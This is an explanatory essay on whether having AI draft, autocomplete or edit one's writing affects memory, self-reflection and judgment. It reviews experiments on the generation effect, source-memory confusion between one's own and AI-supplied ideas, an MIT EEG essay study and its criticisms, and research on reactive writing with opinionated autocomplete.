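# Whether Letting AI Phrase One's Thoughts Weakens Self-Reflection and Judgment

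## What it means to let AI phrase one's thoughts

AI-assisted writing is writing in which a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, supplies some of the words. People use it for work emails and cover letters, and also for personal messages, journal entries and arguments about what they believe. The worry about it starts from an older idea that putting a thought into words can fix it in memory, expose a gap in it, or change it. Someone who lets AI choose the words might lose part of that benefit. How much they lose should depend on the kind of help the AI gives.

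The general name for the activity is articulation: putting a thought, feeling or opinion into words, whether or not anyone else reads them.

### A job offer, written out several ways

Suppose Ruth, a structural engineer, has until Friday to answer a job offer. The new firm pays more and would let her sign off designs herself, but it is four hours from her eighty-one-year-old father. She is leaning towards accepting, doesn't quite know why, and sits down to write out her reasons.

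With only a notebook, she does roughly six things. She retrieves whatever comes to mind about the job: the salary, the phone call from the firm, her father's kitchen. She chooses words, and writes "I want this job because of the money." She reads the sentence back. She notices a mismatch, because she was already pleased during the phone call, before anyone mentioned the salary. She revises the sentence to "I want to stop asking permission." At some point she commits to a sentence, which means she accepts it as what she thinks and is prepared to act on it. Real writers loop through these steps and skip some, so the division is rough, but it is enough to show where an AI comes in.

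With autocomplete, she types "The main reason I want this job is" and the software offers "the opportunity to grow professionally". If she accepts, the software has chosen her words and also cut short her search for an answer. She can reject the phrase, but it would suit almost any job, and her task has shifted from finding a reason to deciding whether a ready-made one will do. Researchers call this reactive writing.

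Ruth could instead ask a model for a draft and give it three bullet points: more pay, sign off designs, far from Dad. She has retrieved the reasons herself, in compressed form, and the model chooses the words. Her bullet points don't relate the reasons to each other, so the model has to do that when it turns them into prose. A sentence that begins "Although the distance from my father is a real consideration" ranks her father below the job, which her notes didn't do. Ruth may agree with the ranking, but she may also not notice it, because every fact in the paragraph is true.

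A model can instead ask Ruth questions, such as "What would you miss in the first month?" She then has to come up with an answer and put it into words. The model chooses only what she is asked about, but that choice still matters, because three questions about salary and none about her father would skew the result. If the model then writes up her answers, she is again reading a draft.

The remaining kind of help is editing, where Ruth writes her page alone and then asks the model to tidy it. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), which looks at how students work with a chatbot, separates editing from draft generation because the student has already developed the material that the AI refines. Ruth has been through all six steps once before she uses the AI. The risk is that the model then changes "I want to stop asking permission" to "I am seeking greater autonomy" and she doesn't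 notice that the two don't mean quite the same thing.

| Kind of help | What the AI takes over | What the writer can now easily skip |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Choosing words, a phrase at a time | Retrieving anything beyond the first suggestion |
| Drafting | Choosing words; ordering and weighting the reasons | Close reading, noticing a mismatch, revising |
| Questioning | Part of retrieval: where to look | Reading earlier answers back |
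| Editing | Revising, and choosing words a second time | Comparing the new wording with the old |

Autocomplete, drafting and editing are forms of co-writing, in which the AI supplies words for the text. Questioning is a form of scaffolding, in which the AI gives prompts and leaves the phrasing to the writer. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), which reviews AI writing systems and compares them with how university writing centres teach, finds that most of the systems generate text for the user.

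A writer who has an AI draft can, in principle, still reread it, notice problems and revise. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a July 2026 poll of 1,106 employed adults about ten work tasks. By their answers, workers used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and majorly reworked or mostly redid 5 percent. These figures don't cover writing alone, since the tasks included analysing data and maintaining records, and a light edit may also mean that the output was fine. Still, the poll suggests that heavy revision is uncommon.

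### Introspection, self-reflection and judgment

Ruth's evening with the notebook involves more than one mental activity, and AI might affect one without touching another.

Introspection is finding out about one's own present thoughts, feelings, motives and preferences. Ruth introspects when she notices that she dreads telling her father. Self-reflection is examining and questioning what one thinks, feels and values, often over time. Ruth self-reflects when she asks why she has taken three jobs in a row mainly because somebody flattered her, and whether she wants to keep living that way. Judgment is reaching a view for reasons one has weighed, including a view on whether someone else's answer is right. Ruth uses judgment when she concludes that she should take the job, and when she decides that the model's paragraph puts her priorities in the wrong order.

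Someone can be good at self-reflection and still show poor judgment. Ruth could understand her own feelings perfectly and still choose badly because she misjudged the firm's finances. Some judgments are also easier for researchers to score because they have a correct answer, such as whether a calculation contains an error. Researchers have no such answer for whether Ruth really wants to stop asking permission. Studies of AI and thinking therefore mostly use tasks that can be scored, and their results about essay quality or problem-solving can't be applied to self-knowledge without further argument.

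### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about AI phrasing tend to make several claims at once, including an authorship claim (the text is less the writer's own), a reflection claim (the writer reflects less on this occasion) and a capacity claim (the writer is later worse at reflecting without AI). Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

The authorship claim is the easiest to test, because researchers can record who produced which words and ask writers whether the text feels like their own. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which sentence-level AI suggestions did not improve the quality of people's writing. Paragraph-level suggestions improved both quality and productivity, but writers felt less ownership of the text and were less satisfied with it. The amount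 of text the AI supplies therefore seems to matter. But ownership doesn't reliably show how much thinking someone did. A minister may have thought hard about a speech that somebody else drafted, and Ruth may feel that "grow professionally" is entirely hers without having thought much about it.

Testing whether letting AI phrase one's thoughts weakens reflection requires looking at the writing process, including what the writer considered, what she rejected, and where she changed her mind. The finished text isn't enough, because a model can produce a thoughtful page for someone who gave the matter no thought. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) shows one workable method. It classified the messages students sent to a chatbot while working on essays by whether they dealt with ideas or only with the surface of the text. It compared an ordinary chatbot with one called MAIKE, which is designed to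 connect reasoning with revision. In the tool's "Think" mode, 64 percent of the average student's rated messages to MAIKE dealt with ideas, compared with 50 percent for the ordinary chatbot. In "Write" mode, the shares were 31 and 17 percent. Because both groups used a chatbot, the study can show which design prompts more reflection, but not how either compares with working without one.

The capacity claim requires the most evidence. Researchers have to start with two similar groups, give AI to one of them, then take it away and test everyone, preferably after a delay. Opinion surveys can't replace this test. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 39 percent of American chatbot users surveyed in May 2026 said they were growing overly dependent on the tools for answers instead of thinking for themselves. This shows how users feel, but a person can feel dependent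 without having lost any ability, or lose a skill without noticing.

### Random assignment, correlation and effect size

Comparing the actual skill of people who use AI with that of people who don't would not settle the capacity claim either, because a correlation between AI use and skill doesn't show that one causes the other. In *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?*, Fuqua and Townsend found that 23 percent of Americans with a bachelor's degree use AI at least weekly to revise their own writing, compared with 12 percent of those with a high school education or less. Weekly users might well write better than everyone else because they are more educated on average, even if AI had no effect on their skill.

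Random assignment deals with this problem by letting chance decide who gets the AI, so that education, motivation and everything else balance out on average between the groups. If the groups then differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the AI is the likely cause.

How large a difference is takes another number. Studies in this field usually report the effect size d, the difference between two group averages counted in standard deviations (the standard deviation being a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average):

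$$d = \frac{\text{average of group A} - \text{average of group B}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If one group averages 54 points on a test and the other 50, and scores have a standard deviation of 10, then d = 0.40. If you pick one person at random from each group, the one from the higher-scoring group has the higher score about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. (For bell-shaped scores with equal spread, the chance is Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.283) ≈ 0.61, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.) So d = 0.40 is a real advantage, but the groups overlap a great deal, and knowing which group someone is in is little help in predicting that person's score.

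*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of the kind needed to test the capacity claim. In it, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing and were then randomly assigned to practise by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, to practise without it, or not to practise. Afterwards everyone rewrote a new letter without AI. The people who had practised with AI scored higher than those who had practised alone (d = 0.38), and the gap was similar in a second test a day later (d = 0.41). At either gap, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the practised-alone group about 61 percent of the time. The difference was smaller when separate raters chose which of two applicants they would rather interview. They picked letters from the AI group 54 percent of the time and letters from the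 practised-alone group 50 percent of the time.

This counts against the capacity claim in its general form. It also counts against the assumption that less effort now must mean less ability later, because the AI group made only about a quarter as many keystrokes during practice. There are two reasons not to extend this result to Ruth. First, practising alone barely helped on this task. A day later, people who had done so performed no better than people who had not practised at all, so the AI group was compared with a weak alternative. Second, the participants were rewriting letters the experimenters gave them, so they were not putting their own feelings into words and could not misdescribe themselves.

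### How common AI-assisted writing is

About half of American adults now use AI to write at least occasionally. According to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, the share who never do so fell from 60 percent in August 2025 to 51 percent in 2026, while the share who do so at least weekly rose from 12 to 17 percent. Fuqua and Townsend's analysis of a January 2026 survey of 1,144 adults gives similar weekly figures. Worldwide, more than a billion people use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists writing among its leading uses, alongside practical guidance and looking for information. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports that one in ten of 10,000 randomly sampled webpages from July 2026 showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them.

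People appear to ask AI to edit text more often than to draft it, but the size of the gap varies between studies. An analysis of over a million ChatGPT conversations, cited by Lira and colleagues, found that writing made up 24 percent of all messages and 40 percent of work messages, and that about two-thirds of the writing requests were for changes to existing text. That category includes critiquing and translating, according to a summary by United Nations University, and the text a user pastes in may be somebody else's. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) sorted the 357 requests that 100 participants made during a story-writing task and found that 38 percent were for editing, 30 percent were for full drafts and 14 percent were for opinions or help with the story.

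The gap between revising and writing with AI is even smaller in surveys, which count people instead of messages. Fuqua and Townsend found that 44 percent of adults had used AI to revise something they had written and 40 percent had used it to write a paragraph or more. The gap may be larger in message counts partly because a person can ask for several changes to one draft.

Most people who use AI for writing don't have it write whole documents, though the practice is more common among frequent users. Among Americans who used AI for writing in August 2025, YouGov found that 48 percent had it revise particular sentences or phrases and 35 percent had it write parts of a document. Eighteen percent had it write entire documents that they then edited, and 8 percent sent such documents unedited. Among frequent users, 35 percent had AI write entire documents that they then edited and sent, compared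 with 10 percent of occasional users.

Most of these figures don't separate routine writing, such as a memo about parking, from personal writing, such as a letter to an estranged brother. The more personal uses are less common but not rare. In October 2025, Lira and colleagues commissioned a Gallup survey of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, in which 53 percent reported using AI for work, 28 percent for personal matters such as life advice, and 17 percent for companionship. Fuqua and Townsend found that 23 percent of adults of all ages had at some point used AI to assess an ethical choice.

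## Memory for words one produced and words AI supplied

If Ruth writes "I want to stop asking permission" in her notebook, she has a fair chance of remembering the sentence next spring. If she instead approves "I am seeking greater autonomy" in a model's draft, she might forget it, or she might remember it and believe she wrote it. Forgetting words and forgetting their source are separate failures, and psychologists studied both for decades before people began writing with chatbots.

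### The generation effect

People tend to remember material they produced better than material they read. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf named this the generation effect in 1978. Their participants learned pairs of words that followed a rule, such as rhyming. Participants in the read condition saw both words whole, while those in the generate condition saw the first word and a fragment of the second, and had to work out the rest. Matuschak's notes on the *Generation effect* quote one pair, for which readers saw "wave" and "cave" and generators saw "wave" and "c??e". Generators who solve the puzzle have the same word in mind as readers, so a later difference in memory should come from whether they produced the word or read it.

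In five experiments, Slamecka and Graf found that participants remembered more of the words they had generated than of words they were given, as Grudzien and Unsworth (2025) recount in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*. The result held whether participants or experimenters set the pace, and whether or not the memory test supplied the first word as a cue.

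Bertsch and colleagues (2007), in *The generation effect*, combined 445 effect sizes from 86 studies and found an average memory advantage of d = 0.40 for generated material. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, pooled 310 experiments and found that people remembered, on average, about 48 percent of what they had read and 58 percent of what they had generated. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, which may mean that some small studies with disappointing results were never published. McCurdy and colleagues estimated that an infinitely large study would find a gap of 8 percentage points instead of 10.

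The size of the effect depends heavily on the study design. The gap was 14 points when the same people read some words and generated others, but 7 when one group read and a different group generated. Bertsch and colleagues had found the same pattern, with d = 0.50 for the first design and 0.28 for the second. At d = 0.28, a randomly chosen person who generated words would outscore a randomly chosen person who read them about 58 percent of the time.

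Someone who writes half her emails herself and has a model write the rest resembles a participant who does both tasks, so she should remember the emails she wrote noticeably better than the model's. Comparing people who always use a model with people who never do is closer to the design with separate groups, so the smaller figure is the better guide there.

### Why producing a word helps

There is poor evidence that harder word puzzles improve memory more than easier ones, as they should if effort explains the benefit of generating words. Effort is the most intuitive explanation, since completing "c??e" takes more work than reading "cave". But when Larry Jacoby made his word puzzles harder in 1978 by removing letters, participants remembered the solutions no better. Later experiments had mixed results. When McCurdy and colleagues pooled the experiments that varied difficulty, generating words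 improved memory over reading them by 18 points on easy tasks and 17 on hard ones.

Grudzien and Unsworth pointed out that these experimenters had no measure of effort independent of the task, so they measured their own participants' pupils, which widen when people concentrate. In all four experiments, pupils widened more when people generated words than when they read them. In the experiments where each person did both tasks, the difference in effort statistically accounted for part of the memory advantage for generated words. This doesn't prove that effort caused the better memory, since something else about generating words could raise both. But it fits the earlier results if making some effort to produce a word improves memory and further difficulty adds little.

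A second explanation, semantic activation, is that searching for a word activates its meaning and its links to other things the person knows, which later help the person remember it. This predicts that generating made-up words should not make them easier to remember. McCurdy and colleagues confirmed this, finding that generating improved memory by 13 points for real words, 21 for numbers and less than 1 for made-up words such as "dand".

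The third explanation is displaced attention. A participant who does both tasks may concentrate on the words she has to generate and neglect the ones she only has to read. Generating would then have no benefit of its own. If this fully explained the effect, the effect should vanish when different people do the reading and the generating, because readers would have no other task to distract them. In those experiments it halves but doesn't vanish. Displaced attention may well inflate the effect when participants do both tasks, but it can't explain the effect that remains when they do only one.

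The evidence so far compares producing a word with reading one, but people who use AI often also judge whether a suggestion will do. Two older experiments that Grudzien and Unsworth describe come closer to this. In 1980 McFarland, Frey and Rhodes asked some participants to produce a word that rhymed with a cue or fitted a sentence, and asked others to judge whether a supplied word did so. Those who produced words remembered more. Hertel likewise found that people recalled solutions they had generated better than solutions they had checked. Someone who considers an autocomplete phrase before accepting it does roughly what the judges and checkers did, so careful reading probably doesn't provide the full memory benefit of producing the words.

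### From word lists to opinions

Some findings suggest that the memory advantage of generating words over reading them should extend to personal writing, and may even be stronger there, although tasks like rhyming "cave" with "wave" involve no opinions or self-reflection. McCurdy and colleagues grouped experiments by how tightly the task constrained the answer. People later remembered 64 percent of their words when they had only a cue word and could respond freely, and 53 percent when they had a cue, a rule and some of the letters. Part of this difference may arise because people with a free choice pick words that are already memorable to them. Writing about one's own reasons is even less constrained than responding freely to a cue word. The advantage of generating over reading was also larger when the test came more than a day later, at 16 percentage points compared with 10 on an immediate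 test, although few experiments waited that long.

Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, argue that generating helps when people can learn the parts of the material one at a time, as with foreign vocabulary. When they have to hold many parts in mind together, as beginners do with an algebraic equation, the benefit can disappear or reverse, and studying a worked solution can be better. They add that experts have less to hold in mind because they can treat many parts as one unit. It's hard to say whether generating her own words would help Ruth. She knows her own life better than anyone, but weighing a salary against a father and a career requires her to hold several things in mind together.

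Typing might matter too. Ritchie and Wilbiks (2026), in *From Thought to Senses*, had 84 students read or generate words by ear, by eye, or both. Generating helped when the students heard the words, with or without seeing them, but not when they only saw the cue and typed an answer. But the students produced the intended word only about 41 percent of the time overall, and significantly less often when typing, so many of them were practising wrong answers. In the studies McCurdy and colleagues pooled, people who generated words by writing or typing still had an advantage of about 9 points.

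Word-list experiments also differ from Ruth's case because the word a person generates in them is normally correct. Ruth's first sentence, "I want this job because of the money", was wrong, and she would presumably remember it better than a wrong sentence from a model. The generation effect is therefore a reason to expect people to remember what they wrote, whether or not it was true.

### The AI Memory Gap experiment

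Source memory is memory for where an idea or sentence came from. According to the leading account, the source monitoring framework, people infer who produced the words, because the memory itself doesn't record it. They use clues such as how the words looked, when they encountered them, and whether they remember struggling to come up with them. When those clues are weak, they rely on a feeling of familiarity or ease.

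Generating usually helps here as well. McCurdy and colleagues found that it improved memory for details such as source and location by 8 points, but slightly worsened memory for visual details such as the colour of the lettering. The benefit can reverse when a person's own material closely resembles somebody else's. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying material the experimenter provided, and later mixed up who had produced a large share of it. A model that writes fluent, relevant sentences about the user's own topic should cause similar confusion.

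Zindulka and colleagues tested this with 184 adults in Britain and the United States. Each participant worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem they came up with five ideas of one to three keywords, then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and every participant worked under all four combinations. When they had the chatbot, they could only paste its text and delete parts of it, so the words came from the AI. The software blocked pasting when they worked without it.

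About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never worked on. The researchers had not warned them about a memory test, and fewer than one in ten guessed that there would be one. For each sentence, participants said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they judged separately whether the idea and the sentence had been their own or had come with AI support, and rated their confidence. The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

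| Who supplied the idea | Who supplied the sentence | Remembered working on it | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Participant | 97% | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | AI | 95% | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 88% | 79% | 89% |

AI use made people slightly less likely to remember working on an item at all. They forgot items more often when the AI supplied the sentence, and most often when it supplied everything, as the generation effect would predict.

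Source memory suffered much more, most of all when the participant and the AI had each done part of the work. When the AI supplied an idea and the participant wrote the sentence, people correctly identified the idea's source only 38 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. They therefore systematically mistook the AI's ideas for their own.

This may have happened because participants saw the sentence again but not the original keywords, so they had to judge whose idea it was partly from the sentence. Someone who recognised her own phrasing could easily conclude that the idea was hers too. If the AI had written the sentence, the same shortcut would lead her to attribute her own idea to the AI, and participants did that 36 percent of the time. The shortcut gave the right answer when one source had supplied both the idea and the sentence, so the relatively good score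 for all-AI items may partly reflect this shortcut as well as memory.

To separate remembering from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a second model, which estimates how often people recognised an item, how often they then truly remembered its source, and which way they guessed when they didn't. People remembered the source of 39 percent of the ideas they recognised and 62 percent of the sentences. When they had to guess, they leaned towards themselves for ideas (57 percent of guesses) and towards the AI for sentences (60 percent). Averaged over all the workflows, the chance that someone recognised an AI idea but called it her own was then roughly

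$$(1 - 0.39) \times 0.57 \approx 0.35$$

or about one in three. The researchers' explanation for the split is that an idea without its wording feels like a thought, and people assume their thoughts are their own, while a smooth finished sentence looks like something a chatbot would write.

Participants overestimated their own accuracy by about 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences. The problem was more serious in mixed workflows. For AI ideas that participants had written up themselves, their confidence about the source averaged 80 out of 100 and was very slightly higher when they were wrong, so feeling certain didn't help them identify where an idea came from.

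Some correct answers about sentences may reflect skill at recognizing chatbot prose instead of memory, since 58 percent of participants mentioned using writing style as a clue. Zindulka and colleagues reply that people usually do little better than chance at spotting AI text, and that their participants did far better than that. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it is easier to tell one's own sentence from a chatbot's than to tell a stranger's from a chatbot's. But style clues would make people look better at remembering sources than they are, so such clues can't explain the poor scores for ideas.

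The experiment also had no condition in which a human partner supplied the ideas. People unknowingly claim human collaborators' ideas as their own too, so the results don't show that AI is worse than a colleague in this respect. But a chatbot, unlike a colleague, is available for every email and journal entry.

### The MIT essay study

The best-known study of memory and AI writing is smaller and much more contested. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 54 people, mostly students at universities around Boston, to three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one could use a search engine with AI answers switched off, and one had no tools. Everyone wrote three essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each essay, on questions such as whether loyalty requires unconditional support. Participants wore a headset that recorded electrical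 activity from the scalp, and an interviewer questioned them right after they finished.

Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants to quote a sentence from their essay without looking. After the first session, none of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group quoted one correctly, compared with 15 of 18 in the search group and 16 of 18 in the group with no tools. Once participants knew the question was coming, 14 of the 18 ChatGPT users quoted a sentence correctly in the second session and 12 in the third, compared with 16 in each of the other groups both times. With groups this small, a gap at least as large as 12 versus 16 would arise by chance about 23 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small counts). People who wrote with ChatGPT could evidently remember a sentence when they had a reason to.

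Kosmyna and colleagues used the brain recordings to measure connectivity, meaning how strongly activity at one electrode predicted activity at another. Connectivity was strongest overall in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. They interpreted the weaker connectivity as lower mental engagement.

Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which nine who had used ChatGPT wrote alone and nine who had written alone used ChatGPT. Each chose a topic they had already written about. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than the unaided group had reached by its later sessions. This is the main evidence for what Kosmyna and colleagues call "cognitive debt", the idea that relying on AI does harm that lasts after people stop using it. But the former ChatGPT users' connectivity was stronger than the unaided group's in its first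 session. That is arguably the fairer comparison, because both groups were writing their first unaided essay, but it is imperfect because the former ChatGPT users were returning to a familiar topic.

The quotation results fit the idea of a debt even less well. In the interviews, seven of the nine people who had given up ChatGPT could quote their new essay correctly, compared with only one of the nine who had just started using it. Difficulty quoting matched the tool people used that day, and three earlier sessions with ChatGPT had no obvious lasting effect.

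In a commentary on the study published in January 2026, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants for a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also note that some comparisons between essay topics rest on two to four essays per group. Their criticisms of the brain analysis are more damaging. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to a thousand statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without making clear how they chose them or corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. They also counted the connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, but a lower count doesn't show that a group's brains were less active overall. In some frequency bands, the ChatGPT group showed stronger connectivity than the search group.

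Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper's discussion chapter reverses the fourth-session quotation result given in its interview chapter. The interview chapter repeats its counts several times and gives matching statistics, so it is more likely to be right, but the contradiction is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from nine people per group. Quoting a sentence is also a narrow test. ChatGPT's sentences may simply be more complex and harder to memorise. The interviewers asked participants to summarise their main arguments, which would have shown whether they understood and remembered what they had submitted, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

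The first-session quotation gap holds up despite these criticisms. A difference between 0 and 16 out of 18 is far too large to blame on a small sample, and it makes sense that people who paste in text without expecting a test don't memorise it. The search group's success also suggests that the problem came from having a tool write the sentences rather than from using outside help in general. The weaker brain connectivity is at most something for a better study to investigate, and these data provide very little support for the claim of a lasting debt. On the project's website, Kosmyna and colleagues call the findings preliminary and warn that they may not apply beyond essays in an educational setting.

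One lesser-known result deserves a larger study. In the fourth session, all nine people who had originally written without tools recognised all three essay questions they had answered in earlier sessions, but only three of the nine original ChatGPT users did. Recognising a question comes closer than quoting an essay verbatim to showing whether people remember having thought about something at all, which is what matters for self-reflection.

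### Mistaking a model's idea for a long-held view

Suppose Ruth gets the idea from a model that her current firm has never trusted her judgment. She finds this plausible and writes a paragraph about it in her own words. Zindulka and colleagues' participants did worst with this combination of an AI's idea and their own wording. By spring, Ruth may well remember the thought as hers, and she could then easily come to believe that she had felt this way for years.

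People forget where they got their ideas all the time, and often it does no harm. If Ruth hears an argument about pensions from a friend and forgets who made it, she can still assess it on its merits. But if an AI model suggests the sentence "I have felt mistrusted for years", that is a claim about her past, and her memory is most of the evidence for it. If her memory is mistaken, thinking harder about the claim won't necessarily correct it. Ruth could also count the same evidence twice. If she forgets that the claim came from the model and the model later repeats it, she may think the model is confirming something she had always believed.

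The opposite mistake could do just as much harm. If Ruth gives the model her three bullet points and it writes the paragraph, she has supplied the ideas but not the words. Participants in that position failed to recognize their own idea as theirs about a third of the time. Ruth might reread the polished sentence about her father, decide it sounds like something a chatbot would add, and discount the one consideration that had been bothering her.

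No one knows how often people make either mistake about their personal views. Zindulka and colleagues chose problems that wouldn't stir up emotions or strong opinions, and they asked who came up with an idea, not how long the participant had believed it. They suspect that people better remember who produced what when a task involves personal reasoning, which would make Ruth's memory more reliable than their participants'. But a flattering or plausible suggestion about oneself may be easier to absorb than one about ocean plastic. A direct test would give people AI suggestions about their own motives, have them write about some of the suggestions in their own words, and ask a few months later which ones they had believed before the experiment. The researchers would need to record everyone's views at the start, because participants' later memories of them would be unreliable.

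## How drafting forms thoughts, and what changes when AI suggests the text

The generation effect helps explain why Ruth might remember writing "I want to stop asking permission", but not how she came to think of it. Psychologists have several accounts of how drafting could produce a new thought. The accounts differ on which part of drafting produces it, which matters because an AI can take over some parts and leave others to the writer.

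### Where new ideas come from during writing

Linda Flower, a writing researcher, and John Hayes, a psychologist, studied composition by asking people to say their thoughts aloud as they wrote. Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, traces the idea that writing is thinking partly to the theory they published in 1981. The theory divides writing into planning, translating and reviewing. Planning covers finding ideas, organising them and setting goals. Translating means turning ideas into sentences, and reviewing means rereading and changing the text. Writers don't go through these processes in order, and may plan in the middle of a sentence or revise one before writing it down.

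On this account, new ideas arise largely because writers change their goals as they write. Ruth set out to explain why the offer was a good one. After writing that it was the money, she saw that this didn't explain why she had been pleased before anyone mentioned the salary, and explaining that became her new goal. Hayes and Flower had already observed in *Writing as Problem Solving* (1980) that writing can change a writer's goals, although they left this out of the model in that paper. Hayes's later review, *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (2012), still treats the text produced so far as an important part of the process. If an AI has written some of that text, the writer's next thought is partly a response to what the AI wrote.

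Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia argued in 1987 that writing changes what people think only when they move back and forth between what to say and how to say it to a reader, so that a difficulty with one forces a change in the other. They called this knowledge transforming, and it is more typical of skilled adults. Suppose Ruth tries to write "Dad will be fine" in a letter to her brother, who would have to do the visiting. She realises that he won't believe it, looks for a convincing reason, and can't find one. She now has to work out whether her father would be fine. Children mostly practise what Bereiter and Scardamalia called knowledge telling. They take a topic, retrieve something about it, check that it fits, write it down, and use it as a cue for the next item. The result may be accurate, but the writer knows roughly what she knew before.

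Much ordinary writing is knowledge telling, with or without AI. If someone was only going to list the advantages of a job, she loses little of this kind of thinking when a model lists them for her.

The psychologist David Galbraith doubted that writers discover ideas only through planning and problem-solving. In his account, people hold most of what they know as a web of associations rather than as finished statements, and writing a full sentence draws on many of those associations at once. The sentence captures only part of what the writer has in mind, and the part it leaves out prompts the next sentence. In experiments he published in 1992, Galbraith had students list their ideas before and after writing. Students who paid little attention to how they came across to others found more new ideas by writing an essay than by making notes, while the reverse was true of those who paid a lot of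 attention to it. Writers may therefore discover ideas in both ways.

These theories have different implications for using AI. If new ideas come from setting goals and solving problems, Ruth could decide on her points and priorities, let a model write the sentences, and lose little as long as she reviewed them carefully. If Galbraith is right, she would lose one of the activities that give her ideas, however good her outline was. Asking writers to think aloud can't settle which theory is right, because people are mostly unaware of how they form sentences.

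### What writing-to-learn experiments measured

If writing produces understanding, people who write about a subject should learn more than people who study it without writing. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments that tested this with pupils in grades 1 to 12. Writing about the material improved learning by 0.30 standard deviations on average. That is close to the size of the generation effect in experiments where one group reads the material and another generates it.

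The benefit was about the same at every level of schooling and in every subject. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023) lists the averages as 0.31 for science, 0.31 for social studies and 0.32 for mathematics. The gain is useful for an inexpensive classroom activity, but smaller than we would expect if "writing is thinking" meant that people can't think properly without writing. Pupils who didn't write evidently learned a good deal by other means.

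Bereiter and Scardamalia's theory suggests that pupils should learn more from arguing a case than from setting out information, since an argument is harder to produce by simply retrieving facts. Graham and colleagues found no reliable sign that the type of writing activity made a difference. The average effect was higher for argumentative texts (0.42) than for informational ones (0.34), but only seven studies used argumentative texts, and the plausible range for their average, 0.17 to 0.67, covers most of the range for informational texts.

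The experiments also don't compare writing a text with editing one that somebody else drafted, which is the comparison that matters most for AI. Graham and colleagues generally excluded studies in which the comparison group also used writing to learn, so the 0.30 describes the difference between writing and not writing. The pupils were learning school subjects, so the result may not carry over to self-knowledge.

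### What 19 writers said about their suggestions

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the writing process changes when an AI suggests words as people type. They asked 19 adults in Britain and the United States to write a short opinion piece about social media's effect on society, on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion. When a participant paused for about two seconds, a model based on GPT-3 suggested a continuation. The researchers had instructed the model to take a side and randomly assigned each participant a version that either praised or criticised social media. Participants learned this only afterwards.

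As soon as a participant finished, an interviewer replayed the whole session on screen, including each suggestion and what the participant did with it. The interviewer paused at important moments to ask what the participant had been thinking. Bhat and colleagues used these accounts to build a three-step model of reactive writing.

The researchers call the first step in this process attention capture. Participants started by searching their memories, much as the older theories describe. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, and another of a wife who had lost friends in political arguments. Then a suggestion appeared, often before they had worked out what to say. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant recalled. "I'm reading the sentence." That participant, a trained writer, began typing fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

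Next comes agreement-governed inclusion, in which the writer decides whether to keep the suggestion. Participants mostly asked themselves whether they agreed with it, and some kept anything that didn't contradict what they had planned to say. Good prose also encouraged participants to accept suggestions. One participant assumed from the polished sentences that whoever wrote them knew the subject, and after about four sentences began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. Another had intended to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms, about fake news, mental health and harassment, because they "weren't wrong".

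Agreeing with a statement about social media is weak evidence that it is your main reason for liking or disliking it, because many such statements are true and most of them aren't a given person's main reason. Ruth could accept "the opportunity to grow professionally" because the job does offer it, and never ask whether that is why she wants the job.

In the last step, post-hoc personalization, writers adapt the text they have accepted. Participants shortened sentences, swapped in words they used more often, and added examples from their own lives, but usually kept the underlying idea. One participant accepted a generic sentence about social media connecting people all over the world, then felt a need to explain why they had said it and wrote about a personal experience. The experience was real, but the participant had looked for it to support a claim already on the page. Starting from the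 experience might have led to a different claim.

Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. Two participants disliked the model's suggestions so much that they argued against them, so their topic still came from the model. Others found the suggestions irritating or unoriginal and fought to keep their own line of thought, so reactive writing isn't inevitable even with an intrusive tool.

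Participants nevertheless felt in control, because they could delete or change anything. One denied being influenced, pointing out that they had rejected some suggestions. This shows the participant was selective, but people can choose freely among the ideas they are offered and still not think of others.

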